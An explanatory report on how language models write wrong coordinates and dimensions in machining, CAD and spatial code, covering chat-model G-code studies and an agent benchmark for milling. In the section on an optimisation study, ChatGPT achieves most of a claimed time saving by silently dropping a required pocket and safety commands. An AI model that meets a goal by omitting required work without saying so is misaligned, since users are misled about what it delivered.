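# How reliably language models write coordinates, dimensions and trajectories as code

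## What a wrong coordinate in generated code is

Large language models now write code that moves physical objects or specifies where they go, such as programs for milling machines, scripts that build solid parts in computer-aided design (CAD), paths for robot arms, and points on a map. The meaning of such code lies mostly in its numbers, so a program can run without an error and still put a hole in the wrong place. Researchers study how models come to write wrong numbers, why the people and software around them tend to miss the mistakes, and what kinds of checks find them.

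A program that drills a single hole is enough to show the difficulty. It is in G-code, the line-by-line language that tells a milling machine or 3D printer where to move and how fast:

```
G21 G90 G54
S1200 M3
G0 Z10
G98 G81 X30 Y15 Z-8 R2 F100
G80 M5
M2
```

Suppose the spindle already holds a drill, and the operator has set the zero point at the lower left corner of a flat plate, on its top surface. The first line selects millimetres (G21), makes each coordinate a position rather than a distance (G90), and picks the zero point to measure from (G54). The second starts the spindle at 1,200 turns a minute, and the third lifts the drill to 10 mm above the plate. The fourth calls G81, a drilling cycle that LinuxCNC, a widely used open-source machine controller, documents as a fixed series of moves. The drill moves quickly sideways to X30 Y15, drops quickly to 2 mm above the plate (R2), moves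 slowly down to 8 mm below the surface (Z-8) at 100 mm a minute (F100), and withdraws to the height it started from (G98). The last two lines end the cycle, stop the spindle and finish the program.

If X30 becomes X20, the machine makes the same moves at the same speeds and drills a clean hole, 8 mm deep but 10 mm to the left of where the drawing has it. The errors the LinuxCNC manual lists for a drilling cycle include giving no coordinates at all, a repeat count that isn't a positive whole number, and a retract height below the bottom of the hole. R-9 would therefore stop this program, because the controller can compare R with Z. It can check X only against the limits of the machine's travel.

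### Frames, positioning modes and tolerance

X30 specifies a position only within a coordinate frame, which consists of an origin, a set of axes and a unit. If the program has G20 instead of G21, the controller reads the number in inches and puts X30 at 762 mm from the corner. G54 selects the first of nine coordinate systems whose origins LinuxCNC stores as machine settings, so the six lines don't show where zero is. If the operator set zero at the corner of the plate and the model assumed the centre, every number can follow correctly from the drawing and every hole will still be off by half the plate's length and half its width. Positions for robots and maps also depend on the frame. A robot position may be relative to the robot's base or to its gripper. *GPSBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle geographic positions, includes a task of converting the latitude and longitude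 of Ngong, Kenya, into metres on a flat grid, which changes both numbers completely but not the place.

G90's counterpart, G91, makes each coordinate an increment from the tool's current position. If the program's first line used G91 and the drill started out touching the corner of the plate, the third line would still lift it 10 mm. In the fourth line, R2 would mean 2 mm above that height, or 12 mm above the plate, and Z-8 would mean 8 mm below R2. The drill would reach the right X and Y but stop 4 mm above the plate and withdraw without cutting. East Tennessee State University's teaching page *Numerical Control Programming* calls both commands modal, meaning that the controller stays in G91 until it receives a G90. A model that edits line 400 of a program therefore has to write coordinates for whichever mode line 12 left in force.

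A tolerance is the largest deviation from the intended dimension that still counts as correct. If a hole should be at X30 with a tolerance of ±0.1 mm, one at X30.05 is good and one at X30.3 is scrap. But a small error in one coordinate can cause a larger error elsewhere in the cut. The LinuxCNC manual advises against defining a half-circle cut by its radius, because in its example a 1% shift of the end point moved the middle of the arc by 7%.

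It also matters whether the model or the computer does the arithmetic. Say a part needs six holes on a circle of radius 20 mm around X50 Y50. A model that writes coordinates directly has to work out a sine to put the second hole at X60 Y67.321. It could instead write X[50+20*cos[60]] Y[50+20*sin[60]], which LinuxCNC can evaluate, or a short Python loop that prints all six lines. The computer then does the calculation, but the model still supplies the centre, radius and angle. *MillBill* (2026), a system for programming milling machines, leaves more to the computer. The model chooses the tool, the depth of cut and the finishing allowance, and geometric algorithms generate every coordinate. The argument for this division is that when a model writes the code for a toolpath (the sequence of positions the cutting tool passes through) itself, one wrong number is enough to machine the wrong part.

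### How a model writes a number

A language model writes numbers the same way it writes prose, one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a short run of characters. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, and the software picks one and appends it.

Models differ in how many tokens they use to write a number. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 also groups digits in threes and that Gemini 2.5 appears to write them singly. The latitude 47.265556 is then four tokens for GPT-5 (47, the decimal point, 265, 556) and nine for Gemini.

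*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) examines what small networks have worked out when they start writing an answer. The networks were trained to add three-digit numbers. Some wrote an answer such as 578 as one token, others as three. Probes, which are simple classifiers, were then trained to read the answer's digits from each network's internal activity at the equals sign just before the answer. They could read all three digits in the networks that wrote one token, but only the digit about to appear in the networks that wrote digit by digit, where the other two stayed near chance. The digit-by-digit networks still added more accurately, at 100% against 85% for networks that both read and wrote whole numbers.

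These were four-layer networks, a tiny fraction of the size of a commercial model, and they wrote their answers backwards, units first, so that no digit depended on a later one. In a coordinate, the digit that moves the hole farthest is written first, and its correct value may depend on a carry from digits the model has not yet written. But Baeumel and colleagues find that models partly work out such later digits in advance when the task needs them, even though training does not directly reward it.

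Ordinary training doesn't reward near misses either. The standard loss at each position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the correct coordinate is X30, two models that give the first digit, 3, the same probability incur the same loss, even if one favours 4, which would put the hole 10 mm out, and the other favours 9, which would put it 60 mm out. *DEL* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of training as "not tailored to number prediction". Its plot of how a model represents the ten digits internally shows only a weak numerical order, in which 0 is close to 8 and 1 is not the nearest digit to 0. Other researchers have added a penalty that grows with distance from the correct digit. Zheng and colleagues argue against this because digits also serve as labels in dates, addresses and serial numbers. They report better results on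 seven mathematics benchmarks with a loss that concentrates probability on the correct digit.

When a model is unsure, its output reflects patterns in its training text. Small digits are more common than large ones in web text, and Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, tested whether models reproduce this imbalance. They built arithmetic problems in which all ten digits are correct equally often, and the open models they tested wrote too many small digits. Mistral-7B often produced the digit 1 more than 12% of the time instead of the correct 10%, and the skew was even stronger in the first incorrect digit of wrong answers.

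In *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* (2026), a Qwen and a Gemma model generated object coordinates for 200 kitchen layouts. Every coordinate from both models was a multiple of 5 cm. Qwen used 109 distinct values and Gemma 49, compared with 605 in real kitchens. The study concludes that the models follow regularities in how people write coordinates and do not calculate them from the constraints in the prompt. A human designer would also write round numbers, so they are poor evidence of a mistake to someone reading the code.

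### Invented, misremembered, miscalculated

Sometimes the input leaves out a number the code needs. *Clarify Before You Draw* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn a written description into CAD code, a program that builds a solid part step by step from its dimensions. In one example, the description calls for an inner circle but doesn't give its radius, so a model that doesn't ask has to make one up. The paper measured error by Chamfer distance, roughly the average gap between the surfaces of the generated part and the intended one. The test set had 2,469 descriptions, about half of them with missing or contradictory dimensions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing code straight from the description, had a mean distance of 7.80 on the paper's scale. When a second model first asked for the missing dimensions, Sonnet's mean distance fell to 0.85.

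The study's design accounts for part of that drop, because Yuan and colleagues kept only the defective descriptions that had made their own code writer's error at least ten times worse, and another language model played the user who answered the questions. The direction of the effect is still hard to doubt. *GLLM* (Abdelaal, Lokadjaja and Engert, 2025) describes a G-code generator with the same precaution, which compares each request with a checklist of parameters and asks the user for any that are missing.

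In other cases the correct number exists, and the model may well have seen it in training but recalls it wrongly. *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-4o was asked 100 times for the coordinates of St. Anne's Column in Innsbruck to six decimal places, a precision of about 11 cm in latitude. The column stands at 47.265556 N, 11.394167 E. The answers contained both a systematic error, a shift in a common direction, and a random one, a scatter from answer to answer. Averaging repeated answers would reduce the scatter but not the shift. The remedy is to look the place up in a geographic database. Machining code can also depend on the model's memory, for instance when a request names a standard motor without giving its bolt spacing.

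Finally, the model can have all the information it needs and still get the sum wrong. Bie and colleagues gave several leading models of the time 100 additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model working unaided, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Two mistakes accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The models either shifted one number by a few places before adding or mishandled a carry in a column that sums to exactly 9 or 10. On the drilled plate, a hole 12 mm to the right of an edge at X18 belongs at X30, but a model that drops the carry would put it at X20.

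Coordinates rarely have 20 digits, and newer models have replaced these, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a single coordinate will be wrong today. But small error rates add up over a long program. Bie and colleagues found that carrying errors are largely independent, so a sum with *n* risky carries, each with probability *p* of error, is right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the same held for a program with 2,000 calculated coordinates and a one-in-a-thousand chance of error in each, the whole program would be right about 14% of the time. Running code removes most of this risk. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only system whose accuracy held up, and its remaining errors came when it didn't use the tool or copied the tool's answer wrongly.

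### What "hallucination" covers

Authors use the word "hallucination" for all of these. Yuan and colleagues write that models "hallucinate dimensions" the user left out. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) applies the word to arithmetic slips and to the false claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Shao and colleagues note that numerical hallucination has no agreed definition, and they include miscounted, wrongly reproduced, substituted and fabricated numbers. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) uses the word just as broadly for code, including both programs that fail to run and programs that run but don't do what the user specified.

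*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) defines hallucination more narrowly, as introducing something that does not exist or cannot hold, such as a nonexistent software module. It classes a wrong boundary in a real algorithm as an error, and the dropped carry would be an error too. The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply to a finished program, since X20 looks the same whatever produced it. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that hallucinations in code generally remain difficult to tell from ordinary mistakes, because both appear as incorrect output. For machine code, it is more practical to ask what supports the number. A hallucinated coordinate is then a number given as a position or dimension that neither the request, the supplied data nor a correct calculation supports.

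Programmers complain most about a different kind of hallucination, a call to a function that doesn't exist. In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) argued that these do the least harm because they raise an error as soon as the code runs. The programmer can then fix the error or paste the message back to the model, and many coding tools already do this automatically. Willison uses "hallucination" only for such inventions, not for other bugs. He sees the real risk in mistakes that no compiler or interpreter catches.

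G-code can contain both errors that the controller rejects and errors that it accepts. If the model had written G811 instead of G81, the controller would have refused the line because no such command exists. Writing X20 instead of X30 is an equally small mistake, but the controller accepts it. Willison suggests catching the second kind by running the program and watching what it does. On a milling machine, that means cutting the part or using a simulator. Either way, the person watching needs the drawing to know that the hole belongs at X30.

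## Chat models writing and editing machine code directly

The simplest way to get G-code from a language model is to paste a request or an existing program into a chat window and copy out the answer. The model writes every number and every command that determines what the numbers mean. It works out positions by next-token prediction alone and has no simulator to test the program in. Three studies published between 2023 and 2026 tried this with 3D-printing files, a cube with five holes and an aluminium car part. Some numbers were wrong, but missing steps caused more of the problems.

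### Moving, scaling and turning a printed shape

In *How Can Large Language Models Help Humans in Design and Manufacturing?* (2023), Makatura, Foshey and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the G-code of a 3D-printed shape, but didn't get a complete program. They attributed this to the length and complexity of G-code. They then had GPT-4 build the shape out of triangles instead, and generated the G-code with a slicer, a program that cuts a 3D model into layers and calculates the nozzle's path through each one.

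In *Towards Foundational AI Models for Additive Manufacturing*, Jignasu, Marshall and colleagues (2023) gave six chat models files that a slicer had produced for a cube, a cylinder and an S-shape. They asked the models to find an error in a file, to move, scale, shear and rotate the shapes, and to say what a file would print. The researchers talked with each model, rephrased the request or supplied a single layer when it got stuck, and checked the resulting paths in a viewer. They did not run a fixed number of trials, so they describe the results rather than report success rates.

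A typical line in such a file is `G1 X104.506 Y100.205 E3.67803`. It moves the nozzle in a straight line to that X and Y while the printer feeds in plastic filament until the running total reaches 3.678 mm. To test error detection, Jignasu and colleagues took the 204-line file for the S-shape and changed G1 in this line to G13, an invalid command. If a model understood the task but missed the error, they gave it a hint that one command was invalid. The table shows the results of this test and of two others, moving a shape 10 mm in X and 20 mm in Y and rotating it 45° counter-clockwise.

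| Model | Finding the invalid command | Moving the shapes | Rotating the shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Found it at once | Cylinder and S-shape incomplete | Cube barely recognisable, part of the cylinder unrotated |
| Claude-2 | Found it after the hint | Outlines complete, filling of the S-shape incomplete | Cylinder and S-shape jumbled, but in the right place |
| GPT-3.5 | Blamed a valid line | Stray line of plastic to the corner of the bed | Part of the cube, unrotated |
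| Bard | Blamed a valid line, with confidence | Outlines and filling incomplete | Wrote a rotation command instead of new coordinates |
| Llama-2-70b | File too long | Malformed code for the cube, no grasp of the other two | Part of the cube |
| Starcoder | Complained of a faulty 3D model | Nothing usable | Nothing usable |

GPT-3.5 blamed a valid line containing E-2, reasoning that a printer can't extrude a negative amount of plastic. Slicers write such lines on purpose to pull the filament back before the nozzle travels. Bard added an extrusion value to a travel move, so accepting its correction would have introduced an error and left the real one in place. GPT-4 succeeded, but the error was an invalid command, and no model had to look for a wrong coordinate, such as X114.506 in place of X104.506.

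Moving a shape only requires adding an offset to each coordinate, but a program with correct coordinates could still be wrong. The cube's outline originally ran from 97.175 to 102.825 mm in both X and Y. Claude-2's version starts at X112.825 Y122.825 and goes to X107.175 Y122.825, both exactly correct. In the S-shape, however, Claude-2 lost part of the infill, the back-and-forth lines that fill the inside of an outline.

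GPT-4 made a different mistake when asked to double the size of the cylinder's first layer. It wrote that it would multiply X and Y by 2 and leave everything else unchanged, and it did so. But E, which controls the amount of filament, should also have changed, because a path twice as long needs twice as much filament. GPT-4's path between its first two points is 1.98 mm long but has only enough filament for 0.99 mm. The printer would run the file without an error and lay down half the plastic needed. Doubling X and Y also moved the cylinder's centre from about X100 Y100 to X200 Y200. Jignasu and colleagues judged the output by the nozzle's path, and by that measure GPT-4 had captured most of the layer.

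The clearest case of wrong arithmetic is Bard's attempt to shear the S-shape, which means slanting it so that points with higher Y values shift farther in X. Bard first returned the coordinates unchanged and then used a wrong formula, so the researchers supplied the right one, *x*′ = *x* + 0.5*y*, which Bard repeated back. That formula moves the first point, X103.655 Y107.765, to X157.538, but Bard wrote X133.542, which is 24 mm short. The next two points were each about 23 mm short, and because the three errors differ slightly, the outline would be bent as well as misplaced.

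Rotation needs two multiplications and an addition or subtraction for each coordinate:

*x*′ = *x* cos θ − *y* sin θ, *y*′ = *x* sin θ + *y* cos θ

No model managed to rotate the coordinates throughout a whole file. Bard avoided the problem with G68, a command that makes the controller rotate its coordinate system, and told the user to paste the original program after it. This is a good idea because, as with loops and formulas, the machine does the arithmetic and the model supplies only one angle. Jignasu and colleagues count the commands as correct. But Bard wrote R-45 and explained in the same answer that positive values turn counter-clockwise, which makes R-45 a clockwise turn. By that rule, a shape at X100 Y100 would land near X141 Y0 instead of X0 Y141. When the user asked for a complete file, Bard produced ten lines that replaced the entire shape with a few invented moves around X10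 Y10.

File length limited all of this, because Jignasu and colleagues had to give files to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in pieces of 500 lines and to Bard in pieces of 350. Some models responded before the last piece despite instructions to wait. Requests about a single layer went much better than requests about a whole file. Claude-2 could take in complete files and described them in more detail, though not always sensibly. It reported that one cube's coordinates ran from 97 to 103 mm and concluded that the cube was 103 mm wide, confusing position with size. It also didn't recognize that the cube stood at an angle. The researchers suspected that short context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) limited spatial reasoning, but considered it too early to conclude this. A year later, *Evaluating Large Language Models for G-Code Debugging, Manipulation, and Comprehension*, a workshop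 version of the study by Jignasu, Marshall and colleagues, still ranked GPT-4 first and Claude-2 second but dropped Bard, which Google had by then absorbed into Gemini.

### A cube with five holes

By 2025 Abdelaal and colleagues were training open models specifically on G-code. Šket, Potočnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for G-code generation in CNC machining*, instead compared two ordinary ChatGPT models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on a single part, a cube with 150 mm sides. Each corner of the top face had a 16 mm hole, 50 mm deep and 25 mm from the edges. A 12 mm hole ran right through the centre, widened to 25 mm for the first 25 mm of its depth. The machine also had to mill 1 mm off the top face. The prompt described the part, the four tools, the machine and the settings the code should use.

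The study had three phases. First, ChatGPT wrote the program. Next, the researchers ran it in the simulator of Siemens NX, a commercial computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) package. Finally, both models had to explain a program and find errors in it. The paper doesn't report how many times the researchers tried each prompt.

GPT-3.5 never produced a fully working program. In its best attempt, the simulator showed four mistakes, all in the milling:

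- a collision between the tool and the workpiece
- repeated moves over the same position
- an arc in the wrong direction
- missing sections of the milling operations

As a result, part of the top face stayed unmilled, and the wide section of the central hole was off centre with an unfinished bottom. Šket and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 could write working code for drilling alone. This may be because drilling needs simpler geometry. The five holes lie at 25, 75 or 125 mm in each direction, measured from a corner of the cube, and the drill only has to move to each position and go down. To widen a hole to 25 mm with the 15 mm milling tool, the tool's centre has to follow a circle of radius 5 mm, a radius the description doesn't give. The program also has to specify the arc's end point, centre and direction.

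GPT-4o's program worked, and in the simulator the part matched the design. This is an advance over GPT-3.5 and everything in the 2023 study, but it is one success on a symmetrical part with round dimensions. Šket and colleagues didn't test free-form surfaces or machines with more than three axes, and they expected both models to struggle with complex geometry.

For the third phase, the researchers wrote their own program for the part and planted three errors in it. They removed M3, the command that starts the spindle, so the tool would push into the metal without turning. They replaced a G1 with G0, which sends the tool into the workpiece at the machine's top speed instead of cutting speed. And they set the spindle to 716,000 turns a minute instead of 7,160. GPT-3.5 found none of the errors and said the code should work. GPT-4o found and corrected all three, explained the danger of each,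 and pointed out some redundant lines. When asked to explain a correct program line by line, GPT-3.5 skipped many commands, including the cutting moves, while GPT-4o covered every line.

Šket and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o could serve as an extra check when no simulator is available. That seems fair for errors of this kind, but the researchers told the model to look for errors, and an experienced machinist could find all three without a drawing. The study didn't include a harder test, such as a hole at X115 instead of X125.

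### The missing pocket

In the third study, ChatGPT edited a program that already worked. *CNC Milling Optimization via Intelligent Algorithms* (*Machines*, 2026) began with a car part milled from a 20 × 45 × 130 mm block of aluminium. SolidCAM, a commercial CAM package, had generated the G-code. The researchers gave ChatGPT the program and the part drawing and asked it to optimise the code for a better-quality product, taking cycle time into account. They set no other conditions.

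They then cut three parts with the original program and three with the rewritten one, all on the same milling machine. Because the same rewritten program produced all three of the second set, the experiment tested the cutting three times but ChatGPT only once.

With ChatGPT's rewritten program, the time per part fell from 2 minutes 39 seconds to 1 minute 45 seconds. (The paper's abstract gives these times as 2.39 and 1.45 minutes and the saving as 37%. In seconds, the saving is 54 out of 159, or 34%.) Average surface roughness fell from 0.68 to 0.11 µm. But the drawing included a pocket, a recess milled into the face of the part, and the rewritten program didn't cut it. The pocket had taken 45 seconds, so omitting it accounts for most of the time saved. Excluding the pocket, ChatGPT saved 9 seconds out of 114, or 8%.

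Two kinds of command that set up or protect the cut had also disappeared. G43 applies tool length compensation. Milling programs switch between tools of different lengths, so the controller keeps a table of those lengths, and LinuxCNC describes G43 as taking the offset from that table. Suppose the tip of a drill is 80 mm below the point on the spindle that the controller tracks. With G43 active, a move to Z10 puts the tip 10 mm above the plate. Without it, the controller moves the tracked point to that height, which drives the tip 70 mm below the surface. The one-drill program in the first section could do without G43 because the operator can set zero by touching that drill to the plate.

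G28 sends the machine to a fixed home position. According to TeachEngineering, a collection of teaching material, the coordinates after G28 give a point to pass through on the way, which lets the programmer lift the tool clear before it travels. Programs use G28 before tool changes and at the end of the program to move the tool away from the part and its clamps. If the line is missing, the next move starts where the last cut ended.

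The researchers put G43 back by hand, because without it the tool would have broken and ruined the part. The times and roughness figures therefore come from a program that a human had already repaired. The smoother surface also mattered little for this part, because the drawing allowed roughness up to 3.2 µm and the original was well within that limit. The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The researchers credit ChatGPT's more aggressive settings, which raised feed rates by 20–50%, but elsewhere in the paper they explain that a slow feed gives a better surface.

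### Why the pocket disappeared

The paper offers three explanations for the failure. The first is that training rewards language models for short output, so ChatGPT removed the longest block of code, the pocket, which made up 31% of the program. The second is that the model processes G-code as text without relating it to the shape it describes. The third is that most examples of "optimised" code in training data are shortened code.

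These three explanations are conjectures. The authors call them hypotheses and say they tested them, but the experiment was one request to one model, and all three predict what happened. Repeating the request many times, making a different operation the longest, or adding an instruction to keep every feature on the drawing could help distinguish them. The explanation about short output is the weakest as stated, because the standard training loss does not reward stopping early. Later stages of training may favour brevity, but the study has no evidence of that.

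A simpler possible explanation is that ChatGPT took the request too literally. The request was for a shorter cycle time and didn't specify that the part had to stay the same. A machinist would take that for granted, but ChatGPT apparently didn't. This explanation fits what ChatGPT did as well as the second hypothesis does.

### Missing steps and wrong numbers

Jignasu and colleagues describe a machine running G-code as a state machine, in which each line changes the state that the next line starts from. Omitting a line can therefore disrupt the lines after it, which wouldn't happen in a list of independent instructions. If a program omits M3 or G43, the tool will do the wrong thing even if every later coordinate is correct, because those coordinates depend on the missing setting. The damage may occur hundreds of lines after the omission.

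When the program loses a pocket, the rest of the part comes out fine. *CNC Milling Optimization via Intelligent Algorithms* checked its parts on a coordinate measuring machine, which touches a surface with a probe and records its position. In height and length, the parts from ChatGPT's program were closer to the drawing than the originals. Checking each number in the program against the drawing would also miss the lost pocket, because the program no longer has any numbers for it. Finding the omission requires going through each feature on the drawing and looking for the lines that are supposed to cut it.

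The same parts had four extra holes, which the paper lists among the reasons for rejecting them but hardly discusses. If the drawing didn't include those holes, the model hallucinated their coordinates, although the paper otherwise treats omission as the program's main fault.

It is harder to say how often these models wrote a wrong coordinate, because none of the three studies counted coordinates and none of the four errors that researchers planted was a wrong position. Bard's sheared S-shape shows that a model could state the right formula and still miss by 24 mm, but that version of Bard no longer exists.

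All the models are old by the standards of late 2026. The 2023 study used models from that year or earlier, and GPT-4o, the newest model that any of the three studies names, came out in May 2024. Although the *Machines* paper appeared in January 2026, its authors used what they call ChatGPT 4.0 in late 2024 or early 2025. Models can now take in far longer files, and agents that run their own geometry code don't have to copy out a toolpath line by line. But a request to save time that doesn't mention the pocket is still incomplete.

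## Frontier agents programming a milling machine

A language model that writes a Python program to generate its G-code doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself, but it still has to choose the right formulas. In November 2026, *MillBill* tested current models on this with 100 parts, most of them much harder than a cube with five holes. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, produced 29 near-perfect parts in simulation and one that was wrong almost everywhere.

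### The parts and the task

The researchers drew the 100 parts from 4,294 models picked at random from GrabCAD, where engineers share CAD files. The parts have between 25 and 179 faces, and their longest sides run from 5 mm to 1.84 m. Each part comes with a material, such as aluminium, steel or titanium, and a stock, the piece the machine starts from. The stock may be a plain bar or plate, or a casting or forging that already has roughly the right shape.

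On a three-axis milling machine, the tool always points down, so the operator has to turn the part and clamp it again to cut another side. Machinists call each clamping a setup, and each setup needs its own program. The benchmark allows six setups, one for each face of a box. The researchers kept a part only if cutters could reach at least 99.5% of the unwanted material from those six sides. Ninety of the 100 parts need more than one setup.

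Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each worked as a code-writing agent, a model that writes and runs its own programs over many steps. They received the part and the stock as STEP files, a standard format that describes each face exactly. They were also told the material, the 0.1 mm tolerance, the machine's limits and the convention for placing coordinates, and were given a library of 75 cutters. For each setup they had to return a finished G-code program, and they got no feedback on it. They could run Python and view images, and had at most 80 turns and $2 per part.

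A third agent used Qwen3.8-27B, an open model small enough to run on a company's own computers. It had up to 160 calls and four hours per part, and unlike the other two, it got two rounds of feedback from the researchers' simulator.

### Scoring a simulated cut

The simulator stores every move of every cutter and can work out whether material remains at any given point. A flat-ended cutter removes a point if, at some moment during a move, the point is no farther from the cutter's axis than the cutter's radius and no lower than its tip.

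To score a part, the researchers placed 600,000 points on the surface of the intended shape. At each point they checked for material 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1 mm outside the surface, and at the same distances inside it. If all four outside positions contain material, the point has excess. If all four inside positions are empty, the program has gouged the part there. The score is the share of the surface with neither fault:

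score = (sum of *aᵢ* over points with no excess and no gouge) / (sum of *aᵢ* over all points)

Here *aᵢ* is the area that point *i* represents. Excess material and gouges lower the score equally, but another pass of the cutter can remove excess material, while a gouged part is usually scrap. *MillBill* therefore reports the two separately.

| Program written by | Parts scored | Within 0.1 mm | Gouged | Excess |
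|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (uncut stock) | 100 | 9.3% | 0% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B agent | 82 | 7.9% | 39.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 agent | 100 | 83.0% | 4.8% | 12.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra agent | 99 | 94.3% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| MillBill, standard plan without a model | 100 | 97.0% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| MillBill with Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 97.4% | 0.5% | 2.1% |

Uncut stock scores above zero because some faces of a bar or plate are already where the finished part needs them. On the 82 parts where Qwen's programs could be scored, uncut stock would have got 10.6% and Qwen got 7.9%, so on average its programs left the workpiece further from the design than the uncut stock was. The other 18 parts could not be scored because Qwen's G-code contained errors such as impossible arcs.

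The averages leave out such failures, which makes the agents look slightly better. *CNCGEN* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a missing result as uncut stock. Under that rule, Qwen's average would fall to about 7.1% and Astra's, which has one unscored part, would fall to about 93.4%, but the ranking would stay the same.

CNCGEN is a network trained on about 50,000 synthetic machining examples to plan operations and toolpaths. *MillBill* didn't test it, because its code isn't public and it doesn't produce G-code. Its published scores can't replace that test, because Zhou and colleagues measured the remaining material on a 4 mm grid, 40 times coarser than the tolerance in *MillBill*.

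Astra and MillBill did about equally well on a typical part, and both have a median score of 98.8%. Astra beat MillBill on 52 parts, lost on 42 and tied on five. MillBill has the higher average because it had fewer low scores. Astra fell below 90% on 18 parts, compared with five for MillBill, and its worst part, at 1.1%, accounts for almost a third of the gap between the two averages.

### A part turned on its side

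According to *MillBill*, the agents made most of their mistakes in the coordinate transformations for sideways setups and in tool offsets. The per-part scores fit this. Astra averaged 98.9% on the ten parts that MillBill cut in a single setup and 90.4% on the 33 parts for which MillBill ran six setups. Opus fell from 94.4% to 76.4%, while MillBill rose slightly, from 95.4% to 97.8%. Parts that need six setups are probably harder in other ways too, so the transformations may not explain all of the agents' drop.

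To see what can go wrong, suppose a block is 100 mm long in x, 60 mm wide in y and 40 mm high in z, with zero at a bottom corner. Its right-hand end has a flat-bottomed hole, 10 mm across and 20 mm deep, centred at y = 15 and z = 10. To cut the hole, the operator stands the block on its left end, so the part's x axis points up.

The program for this setup needs coordinates in a new frame. The benchmark puts zero at the minimum corner of the turned part, meaning the corner with the lowest X, Y and Z. If the operator turns the block about its y axis, the conversion is:

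X = 40 − z, Y = y, Z = x

The old height z now runs horizontally in the opposite direction, so it takes a minus sign, and adding 40 brings the corner back to zero. The centre of the hole should be at X30 Y15, and drilling starts at Z100.

Suppose the agent's code gets the sign wrong and uses X = z. This formula needs no correction of 40, because z already starts at zero. The hole goes to X10 Y15, 20 mm from the correct position. The depth is right, every coordinate lies on the block, and the program runs without an error. Because the mistake is in the formula, it would also misplace every other feature cut from this side, whereas a model that writes numbers digit by digit makes scattered mistakes.

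The faulty formula produces a mirror image of the block, which no way of clamping a real block can do. Its matrix has a determinant of −1, while a rotation must have +1, and an agent could check this in one line of Python. The check wouldn't catch a block turned the wrong way up, because that is still a rotation. The mistake also wouldn't show on a symmetrical part. If the hole were at z = 20, halfway up, both formulas would put it at X20. The five-hole cube that GPT-4o programmed correctly in the earlier chat-model trial wouldn't reveal this kind of mistake either, because flipping its X or Y axis would leave the pattern of holes unchanged.

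The block also shows that a scrap part can score highly. The missing hole leaves excess metal on about 707 mm² of wall and floor, and the wrong hole removed about 79 mm² of the end face. The total surface is some 25,400 mm², so 96.9% is still within tolerance, which is above Astra's average score and just below MillBill's. The block is scrap because the operator can still drill the missing hole but can't undo the wrong one. A score of 97% therefore doesn't mean that 97% of parts are usable, and the benchmark doesn't report how many are.

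G-code normally gives the position of a milling cutter's centre, so the program needs a tool offset equal to the cutter's radius. To mill the outside of a wall at X40 with a 10 mm cutter, it has to send the centre to X45. If it sends the centre to X40, the cutter takes 5 mm off the part. Some agents also added deburring passes, meant to remove the sharp edges left by milling, that cut into the part itself.

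Coding agents have similar trouble with coordinate frames outside machining. *GenXR-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 112 programming tasks for virtual and augmented reality headsets. The best, Claude Opus 5, completed 50.9%. Specialists who reviewed the failed runs found coordinate-frame errors in 64.4% of them. Typically, the code compared two positions measured from different objects without first converting them to a common frame. In one example, the models attached buttons to the root joint of the user's hand instead of the palm.

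*Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning in plain text, suggests one reason. Models had to work out where someone walking on a grid would end up. They did well with compass directions, but with "left" and "right" they lost track of the axes and wrote things like "we turned towards +X, so we're facing -X". Larger models often calculated the new heading correctly but didn't use it in the next step. The researchers suspect that the models have seen too many graphs with the axes in the usual position. A code-writing agent doesn't reason through each move like this, but it has to decide once per setup which way each axis points, and the same habit could mislead it there.

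### Leaving the coordinates to an algorithm

MillBill avoids these errors by never having the model write a coordinate. A neural network first labels the part's holes, pockets, slots and other features, and geometry software measures them. A second program then chooses the setups based on what the cutters can reach. The holder limits this reach because it is much wider than the cutter it grips. With the benchmark's 40 mm holder, a 10 mm cutter that sticks out 50 mm can't mill the floor of a 60 mm deep pocket close to the wall, even though the floor is visible from above. Replacing setup selection with a single setup from the top lowered the score to 66.4%.

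The software then drafts a plan based on standard workshop practice, setting the order of operations, the cutter for each and the cutting speeds. Qwen is first used at this stage. It can change the operations, their order, the tools and settings such as the depth of cut, but it can only use tools from the library, and the software keeps speeds within the machine's limits. Algorithms turn the plan into toolpaths and lift most moves that would cut into the part. After a simulated cut, the software corrects what it can and sends Qwen a list of the remaining faults by feature and operation. Qwen then outputs changes from a fixed list, such as switching a tool or dropping a deburring pass. MillBill builds each program up to three times and keeps the best version.

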